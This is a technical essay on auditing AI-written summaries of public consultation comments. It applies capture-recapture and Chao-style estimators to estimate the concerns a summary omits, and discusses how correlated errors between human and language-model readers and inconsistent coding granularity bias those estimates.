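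A carefully coded random sample can help correct some of these errors. In *Richness estimation with species identity error*, Yen and Chiu (2020) propose using a species inventory of a small area to estimate how often a larger survey misidentifies species. They use this error rate to correct the survey's total, singletons and doubletons before applying an estimator. In an audit, people would code 400 random comments and compare their codes with the model's.

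The omitted share is simple to correct. Suppose the model estimates it at 7.0% for the whole corpus. On the 400 sampled comments, the model's estimate is 7.4%, while people find 8.6%. The model is about 1.2 percentage points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the corpus is 8.2%. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and Chiarucci and colleagues adapted it for their species lists. If the model's errors are similar from one comment to the next, the corrected estimate will be more precise than one from the sample alone.

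This works only if the human-coded comments are a random sample. Nong and colleagues used software to tag 1,522 papers, but the 111 they coded in depth were a shortlist of key papers. A shortlist suits a literature review, but an error rate measured on it might not apply to the other papers.

The model can also do the targeted search. Before anyone reads the random sample, it can search the corpus and list concerns that the summary seems to omit, with a quotation for each. People can check the quotations and discard any concern that is false or already in the summary. The auditor can then add the confirmed concerns to the estimate from the random sample, as in the example with 30 concerns.

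## Using a second reader to find what the first overlooked

Anyone who codes 400 comments will overlook some of the concerns in them, and their notes won't show which ones. An auditor can estimate how many concerns the first reader missed by having a second reader code the same comments separately. If each reader finds most of what the other found, together they have probably found most of the concerns, while little overlap suggests that both missed many.

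### Estimating the total from the overlap

Suppose the 62 concerns in the invented audit came from two readers. A person found 50, a language model found 45, and 33 were on both lists. The person therefore found 33 of the model's 45 concerns, or 73%. If the person found the same share of all the concerns in the 400 comments, the total is 50 divided by 0.73, or about 68.

In symbols, the readers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ concerns, $m$ of them in common, out of an unknown total $N$. Setting the first reader's share of the second list equal to their share of the total gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

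$$\frac{m}{n_2}=\frac{n_1}{N}\quad\text{so}\quad N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

Using a second reader is the simplest kind of capture-recapture, a family of methods that estimate a total from the overlap between lists. Biologists use it to count animals by marking the first catch, releasing it and checking what share of the second catch has marks.

The formula tends to give too high a number when the lists are short, and it fails if they have nothing in common. Chapman's version fixes both problems, and Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker (2025), in *Bias Correction in Multiple Systems Estimation*, describe it as essentially unbiased for two samples:

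$$\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1=\frac{51\times 46}{34}-1=68$$

Since the two readers found 62 concerns between them, they both overlooked about 6. The usual standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)(n_1-m)(n_2-m)}{(m+1)^2(m+2)}}\approx 3.4$$

which gives a 95% interval from 62, the number already found, to about 75.

The auditor shouldn't add these 6 to the Chao bound, which already allows for overlooked concerns.

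The auditor can do the same calculation with mentions to estimate how often the readers recognise a concern when a comment raises it. If the person recorded 800 mentions and the model 780, with 680 in common, they recorded 900 between them and the estimated total is about 918. Together they would have caught 98% of mentions, so the upper limit on how common an undiscovered concern could be would hardly change, unless both readers always miss a particular concern.

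### Why the estimate is usually too low

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the basic method. The population stays the same between the two counts, every member is equally likely to be caught, the two counts are independent, and nobody misidentifies anything. The first holds in an audit because both readers see the same 400 comments, but the other three are doubtful.

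Concerns differ in how easy they are to notice. If the person notices concern $i$ with probability $a_i$ and the model with probability $b_i$, the expected overlap is the sum of $a_ib_i$, and the estimate comes out at roughly

$$\frac{N}{1+\dfrac{\operatorname{cov}(a,b)}{\bar a\,\bar b}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average probabilities. The covariance is positive when the concerns that are hard for one reader are also hard for the other, and the estimate is then too low. If all concerns are equally easy for at least one of the readers, the covariance is zero and the other reader's unevenness does no harm.

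The error can be very large. Suppose there are 50 plain concerns and 50 subtle ones, and each reader notices 90% of the plain ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 50 concerns, and about 41 of these are the same. The estimated total is 61, only 2 more than the 59 they found between them, but they both missed 41. If the second reader's rates are reversed, the two readers share only about 9 concerns and the estimate is 278.

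Concerns that many people raise are easier to find because a reader has more chances to notice them. In the invented audit, 25 concerns have at least three mentions, and both readers probably found all of them. If so, the person found 25 of the remaining 37 and the model found 20, with only 8 in common. Chapman's formula then gives about 60 rare concerns, which means the readers overlooked about 23, instead of the 6 estimated from all the concerns together. The estimate of 23 is rough, with a standard error of about 12 because the overlap is so small, but it is probably closer to the truth than 6.

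Two lists can't show how strongly the readers' errors are linked. Chen, in *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis for Two-Stream Capture-Recapture in Epidemiological Surveillance*, deals with this by fixing the unknown quantity at a range of values and showing how the estimate changes. An auditor can do this with the odds ratio $\theta$, which compares the odds that the model notices a concern when the person has noticed it with the odds when the person hasn't. The person alone found 17 concerns and the model alone found 12, so the number they both overlooked is

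$$\theta\times\frac{17\times 12}{33}\approx 6.2\,\theta$$

If the readers are independent, $\theta$ is 1 and the answer is about 6. If $\theta$ is 3, it is about 19.

### False entries push the estimate up

A model may list a concern that nobody raised. The person won't have found it, so it lengthens the model's list without adding to the overlap. If 5 of the 12 concerns that only the model found were false, the corrected estimate would fall from 68 to 60.5, and the two readers together would have found 57 real concerns.

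*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for a special case. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 175,000 files of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Volunteers who wanted to shorten the proof needed to know which parts were used elsewhere in it. The compiled files record these uses, so Takamatsu and colleagues could test how well a simple text search found them.

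They treated the compiled record as one list and the search results as the other. Suppose the complete list has $C$ items and the search returns $T$ items, $M$ of them correct. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is $CT/M$, so

$$\frac{\text{estimate}}{\text{truth}}=\frac{CT/M}{C}=\frac{T}{M}=\frac{1}{\text{precision}}$$

where precision is the share of the search results that are correct. The share of real items that the search finds has no effect. For uses that cross from one file to another, the simplest search found only 16% of the real ones, but 82% of its results were correct, so the estimate was 1.22 times the truth. A more careful search found 45% with a precision of 87%, and its estimate was 1.14 times the truth.

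The usual 95% interval for the simplest search ran from 90,654 to 91,930, but the true number was 74,660. A narrow interval means that chance had little effect on the estimate, but the assumptions behind the estimate may still be wrong.

The exact rule needs one complete list, which an auditor doesn't have, but false entries raise the estimate even without one. The auditor can remove many of them by checking the quotations behind each mention before counting the overlap. The estimate also rises if the readers describe the same concern in different words and the auditor fails to match them, because this shrinks the overlap.

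### Software inspectors have tried this since the 1990s

Software teams often have several people check a design for defects before building it. In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed planting known defects in a program and measuring the share testers found, although critics later argued that planted defects were much easier to find than natural ones. In 1973 S. L. Basin instead used the overlap between the defects two testers found. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Eick and colleagues first applied capture-recapture to software inspections in 1992, using 13 reviews of requirements and designs. They didn't know the true number of defects, so they could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

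*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on four requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. Professionals at a NASA centre had read the documents in two experiments. For each document, Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of a given size from its readers and compared the teams' estimates with the true number of defects.

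With two inspectors, the median estimate was 45% too low for the model behind Lincoln-Petersen, 36% too low for a simpler one and 52% too low for the jackknife. Chao's estimator was less biased but occasionally far too high. With three inspectors, the jackknife was still 28% too low. Briand and colleagues advise against using these methods with fewer than four inspectors unless they have been shown to work in that setting. With four or more, the methods that allow for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors of about 5% to 16%. An auditor with that many readers could use the same methods, counting how many readers found each concern instead of how many comments raise it.

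Dividing 68 by 0.55 would correct for the usual shortfall and give about 123 concerns, but that figure might not be reliable. Briand and colleagues tried this kind of correction, using the errors on some documents to adjust the estimates for another. With two inspectors, it roughly doubled to quadrupled the variance, and many estimates for individual documents were still far off.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method's estimates are too low, and attributed this to assumptions that software work doesn't fully meet. An estimate from two readers can therefore warn the auditor that the coding is poor, but a reassuring estimate is weak evidence that the coding is good.

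Language models have the same problem. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude, in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4, a model from a different company, each reviewed them. One review found 56 of the errors and the other 64, with 35 in common. Chapman's formula gives a total of about 102, which implies that 17 errors were missed by both reviewers, but the actual number was 65. The odds ratio was about 3.7. The same ratio in the invented audit would mean that the readers overlooked 23 concerns, which matches the estimate from the rare concerns alone.

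### Do people and models overlook the same things?

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compares how people and models screened 1,131 records for a review of research on what people communicate with their gaze. The task was to decide from titles and abstracts which records to read in full. An expert screened all of them, four trained students each screened a share, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini models screened them in seven separate runs. Of the records the researchers then read in full, 316 were eligible for the review.

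The table applies Chapman's formula to five pairs of these screenings, as if nobody knew about the 316. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, it uses the runs that received the records in files of about 100.

| Pair | Eligible records each found | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and students | 262 and 260 | 212 | 310 | 321 |
| Expert and GPT-5.4 | 262 and 261 | 216 | 307 | 317 |
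| Students and GPT-5.4 | 260 and 261 | 225 | 296 | 302 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 244 and 261 | 210 | 295 | 303 |
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 261 and 262 | 247 | 276 | 277 |

The worst estimate comes from running the same model, GPT-5.4, twice. The formula implies that the two runs missed about one record between them, but they missed at least 40. The estimate is too low because the second run mostly repeated the first run's mistakes. Poor reading doesn't explain the error, since each run found about as many eligible records as the expert.

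The pairs that include the expert look very accurate, but the true total may be higher than 316. Figalová and colleagues read a record in full only if at least one of four screenings had kept it: the expert's, the students', the first GPT-5.4 run or a Gemini 3 run. They point out that they therefore could not count eligible records that all four missed. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 records that all four had rejected, and on a second look, two of them would have needed a full reading.

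Seven of the eligible records each turned up in only one of the nine screenings. The expert found six of these and the students found one. This is some evidence that people notice things models don't, but the comparison favours people. The expert also decided which records were eligible, and a record that one GPT-5.4 run found had several more chances to turn up in another, so it was less likely to count as unique. The models also found six records that both the expert and the students had missed.

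*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a task closer to listing concerns. Models and experts named the limitations of research papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to name the same limitations, while the experts usually named different, complementary ones.

Models can also miss the same things because of the instructions they receive. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models look for numerical limits in the loan terms that US companies disclose in their annual reports. Other models then read a sample of the reports in full. They found a limit in about 1 in 20 of those where all four had agreed there was none. Gun estimates that all four missed the limit in one in eight of the reports that contained one.

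Gun traced all 16 sampled misses to rules that the four models shared, such as which passages they received and what the prompt asked for. Comparing the models' answers couldn't reveal these errors, because all four models made them. An audit has the same problem if it gives both readers the same shortened comments or the same list of topics to look for. The second reader should get the full text and an open question, and shouldn't see the first reader's list.

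### Why running the summarizer again doesn't help

Checking a summary by running the model again and comparing the two lists, without human reading, can greatly underestimate the number of concerns. Suppose each run lists 25 concerns, with 22 in common. Chapman's formula gives a total of about 28, which makes the first summary seem nearly complete, even though the auditor has already found 62 concerns in only 4% of the comments.

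The two runs summarize the same comments, so they differ only in which concerns the model mentions and are not separate samples of opinion. The overlap therefore estimates how many concerns this model tends to include in a summary of this length. If the model always leaves out concerns that only a few people raise, no number of reruns will reveal them.

A second model adds little if it is closely related to the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers. Two judges trained the same way from the same base model, with different random seeds, made many of the same errors. Adding the second was worth only 0.11 of an independent judge.

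A model from another company may be a somewhat better second reader. In Song's experiment, findings overlapped by 52% between reviews by the same model and by 37% to 46% between reviews by different models. But even models from different companies can make very similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas people's errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

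More models can still help the auditor find concerns, as long as the auditor keeps concerns that only a minority of them find. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In an audit, a concern that only one model notices may be one the summary missed. The auditor can use several models for the targeted search, but should not use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many concerns remain.

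## Deciding when two comments raise the same concern

Two careful coders can read the same comments correctly and still count different numbers of concerns. Suppose one comment warns that a new parking charge would close village shops, another that it would hurt market traders, and a third that it would keep tourists away. One coder records a single concern about the local economy, with three mentions. The other records three singletons (concerns mentioned only once), which leads to a higher estimate of undiscovered concerns.

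An auditor has to define the concerns while counting them, whereas Corbet could rely on taxonomists to decide which butterflies belonged to the same species. Software can group near-identical letters, but it can't determine whether a comment about village shops and one about market traders raise the same concern.

### Who draws up the categories

US agencies often have analysts group comments by concern in two stages. NSG's *Comment Processing* describes how a US Forest Service team labels each passage with a subject code, then condenses the passages under each code into a list of distinct concern statements. The agency uses that list to respond to the public.

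The National Park Service's *Public Scoping Comment Summary Report* (2019) gives both levels for a plan about ranching and wild elk at Point Reyes in California. Analysts read more than 1,350 letters and other submissions, and sorted the new points into 24 codes and 85 concern statements. Of the 85 statements, 62 open by referring to a single commenter. If that wording is literal, 73% of the statements are singletons, but only five of the 24 codes rest on one statement from one person. (The 73% is probably higher than usual, because the analysts looked for points that an earlier round of comments hadn't raised.)

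The statements also vary in how specific they are. One person's request to grow quinoa has its own entry, while "multiple suggestions" about trails share a single entry. An estimator would count each entry as one concern.

Text clustering software can also form the categories. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers had language models list the themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. They turned the themes into embeddings, clustered them under many settings, and kept the settings with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The model then named each cluster from its keywords and three typical themes. A good score means that the clusters are well separated, but it doesn't mean that an official would need to treat them as separate issues.

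A model can also write the whole scheme itself, and it may choose broader categories than a person would. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), a trained researcher divided 7 broad codes into 65 narrower ones, while a model divided 10 into 22. All but one of the model's codes had a counterpart in the human scheme, so the schemes differed mainly in how finely they divided the material. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) also found that a model used fewer distinct codes than people did. This was surprising because the model coded each passage without seeing its earlier codes, which could easily have produced extra variants of the same code.

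### Between 15 and 237 themes in the same comments

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a US rule about what shops must stock to accept SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. Each model judged whether a comment supported the rule and named its main argument in one or two words. They repeated this with five versions of the prompt.

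| Model | Average number of themes | Average accuracy on support or opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 137 | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 162 | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 232 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 237 | 92.7% |

The models would have scored about equally on a test of identifying support or opposition, even though one produced 73% more themes than another. The number of themes also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 196 to 288 for GPT-5.4.

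Some of this variety is only in the wording, since "Access" and "Accessibility" count as two themes. Najera and colleagues also compared the models comment by comment, and found that all four chose the same theme for only 1.4% of comments. For 78%, the models chose three or four different themes between them. But one of those comments had labels such as "Reduced Access", "Access Loss" and "Food Access", which an auditor might well treat as one concern.

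Asking for a single main argument also makes the models appear to disagree more than they do. A convenience store worker wrote that the rule would make perishable food go to waste. GPT-5.4 labelled this a burden on small stores and Gemini labelled it inventory waste, but an auditor can record both.

The researchers then gave the models 17 categories that nutrition experts had written for these comments. The number of themes fell to 15 or 16, and all four models now agreed on 30% of comments. Najera and colleagues argue that the fixed list suppresses disagreement rather than resolving it. The models still matched a person's choice of category only 41% to 70% of the time.

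In a smaller test, one person labelled 40 of the comments, then saw the models' labels and could revise. The person changed 21 labels, and 9 of the new ones matched nothing any model had offered in the first round. This suggests that a model's list can leave out reasonable ways of reading a comment. But a new framing isn't necessarily a new concern. In one case the person replaced "improves health of less-affluent people" with a label about the health of the whole population, which is mostly a change in breadth. New framings also weren't unique to people, since Llama produced 12 when it revised its labels. The number of new framings also depends on a clustering threshold that Najera and colleagues acknowledge they had no principled way to choose.

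### When fine matching makes everything look new

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, directly tested how the fineness of the categories affects the Chao bound, though they counted pieces of prompts rather than opinions. They searched for short instructions that improve a model's answers, such as "no filler words", and wanted to know how many they had missed. For each of five benchmarks, they collected 180 instructions in three separate runs.

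They treated two instructions as the same if the instructions had enough words in common. The fine rule required the shared words to make up at least half of all the distinct words in the pair, and the coarse rule required at least a quarter. For example, "village shops will close" and "small shops may close" share two of six distinct words, so they match under the coarse rule but not the fine one. "Rural stores cannot survive" makes much the same point but shares no words with either comment, so it doesn't match them under either rule.

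Under the fine rule, nearly every instruction was new. If all 180 had been different, the small-sample Chao formula would have given a minimum of about 16,000 unseen instructions. Under the coarse rule, the same data gave estimated totals of about 191 to 550, depending on the benchmark. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether the supply of new instructions seems to run out depends on how finely instructions are matched, not on the task. The coarse estimates were also unstable. One estimate of 337 changed to between 159 and 498, depending on which of the three runs was left out.

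Biologists have a similar problem when they identify species from DNA. They often group sequences that differ by less than a set amount, such as 3%. *Divergence thresholds and divergent biodiversity estimates* describes how errors in reading DNA can push a sequence past that limit, so that biologists count a species that doesn't exist.

### How a few coding errors change the floor

Coders can choose a finer scheme, and if they apply it consistently, the Chao bound is a valid floor for the number of concerns at that level. Breaking the scheme's rules can distort the estimate, because the formula squares the number of singletons and divides by the number of doubletons. Wrongly splitting a doubleton adds two singletons and removes a doubleton, and both changes raise the estimate.

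The table shows the effect on the missed concerns in the invented audit.

| Coding error | Missed singletons ($Q_1$) | Missed doubletons ($Q_2$) | Floor on undiscovered missed concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pairs of singletons wrongly merged | 11 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Two pairs of singletons wrongly merged | 17 | 10 | 14.4 |
| None | 21 | 8 | 27.5 |
| Two doubletons wrongly split | 25 | 6 | 52.0 |
| Five doubletons wrongly split | 31 | 3 | 159.8 |

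Five wrong splits raise the floor from 27.5 to about 160, which may no longer be a floor. In the even corpus described earlier, the summary missed 58 concerns in total, but an auditor who made these five errors would list 45 missed concerns, add 160 and report a minimum of about 205. Reporting the lower confidence limit wouldn't help much, because it doesn't allow for coding mistakes and would still be about 100.

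Wrongly merging singletons instead lowers the floor, which still holds but becomes too low to be much use. But if a coder merges a doubleton into a concern that dozens of people raise, the floor rises slightly, to 31.4, because there are fewer doubletons to divide by.

The omitted share is much less sensitive to splitting. Splitting five missed doubletons leaves it at 8.6%, because the summary still omits the same 77 mentions. The same split raises the estimated missing mass from 2.8% to 3.9%.

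Redundant entries are common even in lists that people have made carefully. In *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, Shi and Cocarascu (2026) re-examined a dataset for testing summaries of arguments, which matches arguments to short statements called key points. Annotators judged that nearly half of the key points could be removed without losing a distinct idea. For example, one annotator reduced five points in favour of compulsory child vaccination to two, merging "necessary to protect others" into "saves lives". An official might want to keep those separate, because protecting other people is a reason to make vaccination compulsory rather than merely available. So the figure of nearly half partly reflects how finely the annotators chose to divide ideas.

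### Estimating how many singletons are real

Microbiologists have a statistical correction for the false singletons that come from DNA sequencing errors. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, discard the observed number of singletons and estimate the true number from the kinds that appear two, three and four times:

$$\hat Q_1=\frac{2Q_2^2}{3Q_3}+2Q_2\left(\frac{Q_2}{3Q_3}-\frac{Q_3}{4Q_4}\right)$$

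The first term applies the inequality behind the Chao bound one frequency count higher, using doubletons and tripletons to give a minimum for the number of singletons. The second term corrects for that minimum being too low, using Good-Turing estimates of how common the doubletons and tripletons are.

In viral DNA from pig faeces, the correction cut the number of singletons from 8,025 to 2,831 and the Chao bound from 62,057 kinds to 10,261. Two other methods gave about 2,000 and 846,000 kinds for the same sample. Chiu and Chao tested their method on simulated communities of 2,000 species, in which each observation had a 10% chance of becoming a false new species. The corrected counts were generally close to the truth, but too low when the sample was small and some species were much more common than others.

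For the invented audit, assume again that four missed concerns have three mentions each and seven have four. The formula gives about 19 missed singletons, close to the 21 the auditor recorded, so there is no sign of false ones. Now suppose the coders also give separate labels to ten oddly worded comments about common concerns, and class all ten as missed. The auditor then records 31 missed singletons, and the uncorrected floor rises from 27.5 to about 60. The correction still gives about 19 singletons and lowers the floor to about 23, close to the original.

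But the correction fails if the extra singletons come from split doubletons, because it assumes the number of doubletons is right. With five doubletons split, it estimates only about two real singletons, and the floor falls from 160 to less than 1. Chiu and Chao suggest estimating the number of doubletons from higher counts if it is doubtful too, but warn that this makes the result more variable.

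An audit sample also contains too few concerns for the formula to be reliable. If seven of the missed concerns had three mentions, one had four and three had five, the estimated number of singletons would be minus 16. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* applied the method to insect DNA and adjusted it because sparse data could give negative estimates.

The simplest alternative is to delete all singletons, but that reduces the Chao bound to zero undiscovered concerns. Some software does this, and the user may not notice. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* points out that DADA2, a program for cleaning DNA data, removes singletons, while Deblur, a similar program, keeps them. Text clustering has the same effect if it discards comments that fit no cluster. Some of the deleted singletons may be real. In the study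 of DNA thresholds, keeping singletons created extra entries for species already on the list, but in a few cases it also revealed species that would otherwise have been missed.

An auditor can easily reread 25 comments, which is a better option than microbiologists have with thousands of singletons. The formula is probably most useful as a warning. If it gives far fewer singletons than the coders recorded, the coders should check whether they mistakenly recorded one concern as several.

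### Does "economic effects" capture a worry about village shops?

The auditor also has to match the finished list of concerns to the summary. If "economic effects" counts as covering the warning that a parking charge would close village shops, it also covers concerns about market traders, tourism, wages and house prices. A summary made up of headings such as "economic effects", "environmental effects" and "fairness" could then score almost perfectly while giving officials very little information.

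*From Key Points to Key Point Hierarchy* (Cattan, Eden and colleagues, 2023) arranges points from hotel and product reviews from general to specific. Praise for the housekeeping supports the claim that the staff were great, but praise for the staff doesn't imply anything about housekeeping. An auditor can apply the same logic and count a specific concern as captured only if it follows from the summary's text. One test is to give someone only the summary and ask whether they can tell that anyone was worried about village shops.

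Summary evaluations don't always penalise vagueness. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a good set of summaries as one with "adequate granularity", but its scores measure only coverage and redundancy. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* separately rates how well a summary represents an opinion and how much detailed, varied information it conveys. This helps because a vague summary could score well on representation but badly on information. But an auditor would need people to give both ratings, since general-purpose models' ratings agree only weakly with human ones.

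The auditor can also separate concerns stated in the summary from those that only fall under one of its headings. If 9 of the 22 captured concerns, with 200 mentions between them, were covered only by a heading, counting them as missed would raise the omitted share from 8.6% to 30.8%. Reporting both figures shows officials how much the omitted share depends on whether a heading counts as capturing a concern.

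Coders can also overlook a genuine match. In the dataset that Shi and Cocarascu re-examined, some arguments were labeled as matching no key point. When annotators checked these for one topic, they confirmed only 34% and matched the rest to a key point already on the list. If only 34% of the missed concerns in the invented audit were really missing, with the same share among singletons and doubletons, the minimum would fall from 67 to about 23. Annotators also judged that only 68% of the arguments already matched to a key point in the dataset shared its reasoning.

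### Written rules, double coding and levels of detail

The auditor should write the rules for grouping and matching before reading the sample. One reasonable rule is that two comments raise the same concern if a single reply from officials would answer both. For instance, a promise of free parking for the first hour might answer both the shopkeepers and the market traders, but not the tourists, who stay all day. Each concern also needs a definition, with an example of a comment that fits and a similar one that doesn't.

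The wording should then stay fixed. Spangher and colleagues had a model judge whether a concept applied to a text, once with only the concept's name and once with a definition added. The verdict changed in 46% of cases. Two coders may likewise disagree only because one works from a heading and the other from a full definition.

Two people should code the same comments separately and then settle their differences. Cattan and colleagues had three annotators do this for each of 12 sets of key points. Each annotator spent about an hour per set, followed by another hour of discussion. A second team repeated the exercise on part of the data, and its agreement score with the first team was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Discussion had raised individual scores by 5 or 6 percentage points.

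The share of pairs on which two coders agree is misleading here, because most pairs are obviously unrelated. In Cattan and colleagues' data, only 1,418 of 24,430 pairs were related, so someone who marked every pair as unrelated would have been right 94% of the time. It's more informative to consider only the pairs that at least one coder grouped together and report the share that both did.

An auditor with little time can concentrate on the rarest concerns. Comparing each of the 25 singletons with every other concern on the list means checking about 1,200 pairs, and software can suggest which to look at first. The coders should also check whether the two comments behind each of the 12 doubletons really make the same point, because looking only for singletons to merge will tend to push the floor down. They should do this without knowing which concerns the summary missed. If they still can't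 agree, the auditor can calculate the floor from each coder's list and report both.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't make one level of detail correct, so the auditor should choose two or three levels in advance and report results for each. The example below shows how this might look for the invented audit, with made-up figures for the broad topics and detailed points.

| Invented data | Broad topics | Concerns | Detailed points |
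|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the audit sample | 14 | 62 | 110 |
| Missed by the summary | 2 | 40 | 84 |
| Missed singletons and doubletons | 0 and 1 | 21 and 8 | 58 and 16 |
| Omitted share of mentions | 1.3% | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Estimated minimum number missed | 2 | 67 | 189 |

An official could conclude from this that the summary includes nearly every broad topic but leaves out most of the detail, which they couldn't learn from a single figure of 67 missed concerns.

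The upper limit on how common an undiscovered concern can be hardly depends on the level of detail. Allowing for 50,000 concerns at each of three levels (broad topics, concerns and detailed points), instead of 50,000 in total, raises the limit only from 3.5% to 3.7%. The higher limit then applies to all three levels at once.

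## When many concerns are each held by very few people

In the invented audit, the Chao bound implies that the corpus contains at least 88 concerns, 26 more than the 62 in the sample. The true number could be several times higher if the corpus has a heavy tail, with many concerns that very few comments raise, as the uneven corpus described earlier does.

### Power laws and Zipf's law

The best-studied heavy tails follow a power law. In that case, the number of concerns with a prevalence above $x$ is roughly

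$$c\,x^{-b}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $b$ is a number between 0 and 1. A larger $b$ means a heavier tail. Suppose $b$ is 0.5 and ten concerns each appear in more than 1% of comments. Then about 32 concerns appear in more than 0.1% of comments and about 100 in more than 0.01%, which in a corpus of 10,000 is a single comment.

An auditor who reads $n$ comments therefore finds a number of concerns roughly proportional to $n^b$. If $b$ is 0.5, reading four times as many comments doubles the number of concerns found. New concerns turn up more and more slowly but never stop appearing. A real corpus is finite, but the auditor can treat its 10,000 comments as a sample of everything people might have written, and use the same formula to predict how many concerns the whole corpus contains.

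Linguists see this pattern in word frequencies. Ohannessian and Dahleh, in *Distribution-Dependent Performance of the Good-Turing Estimator for the Missing Mass*, quote George Zipf, who wrote in 1949 that a word's frequency multiplied by its rank in a frequency list is constant. The tenth most common word is therefore about ten times as common as the hundredth. Linguists call models of such vocabularies "large number of rare events" (LNRE) models.

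In the general form of Zipf's law, the frequency of the word at rank $j$ is proportional to $j^{-s}$, and $b$ is $1/s$ when $s$ is above 1. Zipf's own version has $s=1$, which puts $b$ at its upper limit of 1. *The Evolution of Language in Social Media Comments* (2024) fitted the law to individual users' comments and found values of $s$ centred near 0.7. With $s$ that low, the law can't hold for an unlimited vocabulary, because the frequencies would add up to more than 100%. The pattern has to stop at some rank, so it is risky to extend a fitted curve far beyond the data.

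### Few studies have measured the tail in consultations

An auditor would like to know $b$ for public comments, but very little published data shows how many comments raise each concern. The DOCKET data on US federal rules come closest. Spangher and colleagues made about 1.02 million links between claims in public comments and specific provisions of proposed rules. With roughly 302,000 provisions, that is 3.4 links per provision on average, but the average doesn't show how many provisions drew only one or two comments. Two comments on the same provision can also raise different concerns.

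Most coding schemes can't show a tail of rare concerns because they use a fixed list, with nowhere to record a point that isn't on it. For example, *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) reports how often each of 23 features occurs in 70,075 comments to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Of these comments, 14.5% argued that a rule was burdensome and 10.0% that the agency was overreaching.

Datasets for testing summaries may also leave out rare arguments. *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (van der Meer et al., 2024) compares three such datasets. The standard one excludes arguments that few people made, and an expert debater wrote its key points without seeing the arguments. The other two keep rare arguments, and one comes from a citizen consultation on COVID-19 policy. The systems tested, including an early version of ChatGPT, did worse on arguments that few people shared.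 A summarizer could therefore do well on the standard dataset and still miss most rare arguments.

Online discussion provides some indirect evidence. *Dynamics of collective minds in online communities* (2025) found heavy-tailed frequencies for the topics of news headlines, but the curve was a power law multiplied by a logarithmic term, and its exponent varied between communities. So even if public comments do follow a power law, an auditor probably can't use a value of $b$ from another consultation.

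### Why the Chao estimate never catches up

Under a power law, the numbers of singletons and doubletons depend only on $b$ and the number of concerns found. Suppose the auditor has read $n$ comments and found $K$ concerns. Since $K$ grows like $n^b$, the next comment adds about $bK/n$ new concerns on average. The leave-one-out argument puts the same quantity at $Q_1/n$, so

$$Q_1 = bK$$

The doubletons follow from how the number of singletons changes. Each further comment adds about $Q_1/n$ new singletons and turns about $2Q_2/n$ of the old ones into doubletons. The number of singletons also grows like $n^b$, so the net gain must be $bQ_1/n$. This gives

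$$Q_2 = \frac{(1-b)\,Q_1}{2} = \frac{b(1-b)}{2}\,K$$

Ohannessian (2012), in *On Inference about Rare Events*, gives the full theorem, which also covers tails that follow a power law only approximately. Putting both results into the Chao formula gives the estimated number of unseen concerns:

$$\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2} = \frac{b}{1-b}\,K$$

The ratio of estimated unseen concerns to found ones doesn't depend on how many comments the auditor has read. When $b$ is 0.5, the two numbers are always equal, so the list looks half complete after 400 comments and also after 400,000. Quadrupling the sample doubles the list, so the auditor has then found as many concerns as the formula had predicted in total, but the new prediction is twice as high.

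The table compares the Chao total with the number of concerns in a corpus 25 times the size of the sample, as in the invented audit.

| $b$ | Singletons, as a share of concerns found | Doubletons, as a share of concerns found | Chao total, as a multiple of concerns found | Concerns in the corpus, as a multiple of concerns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 8% | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 12% | 1.7 | 3.6 |
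| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 2 | 5 |
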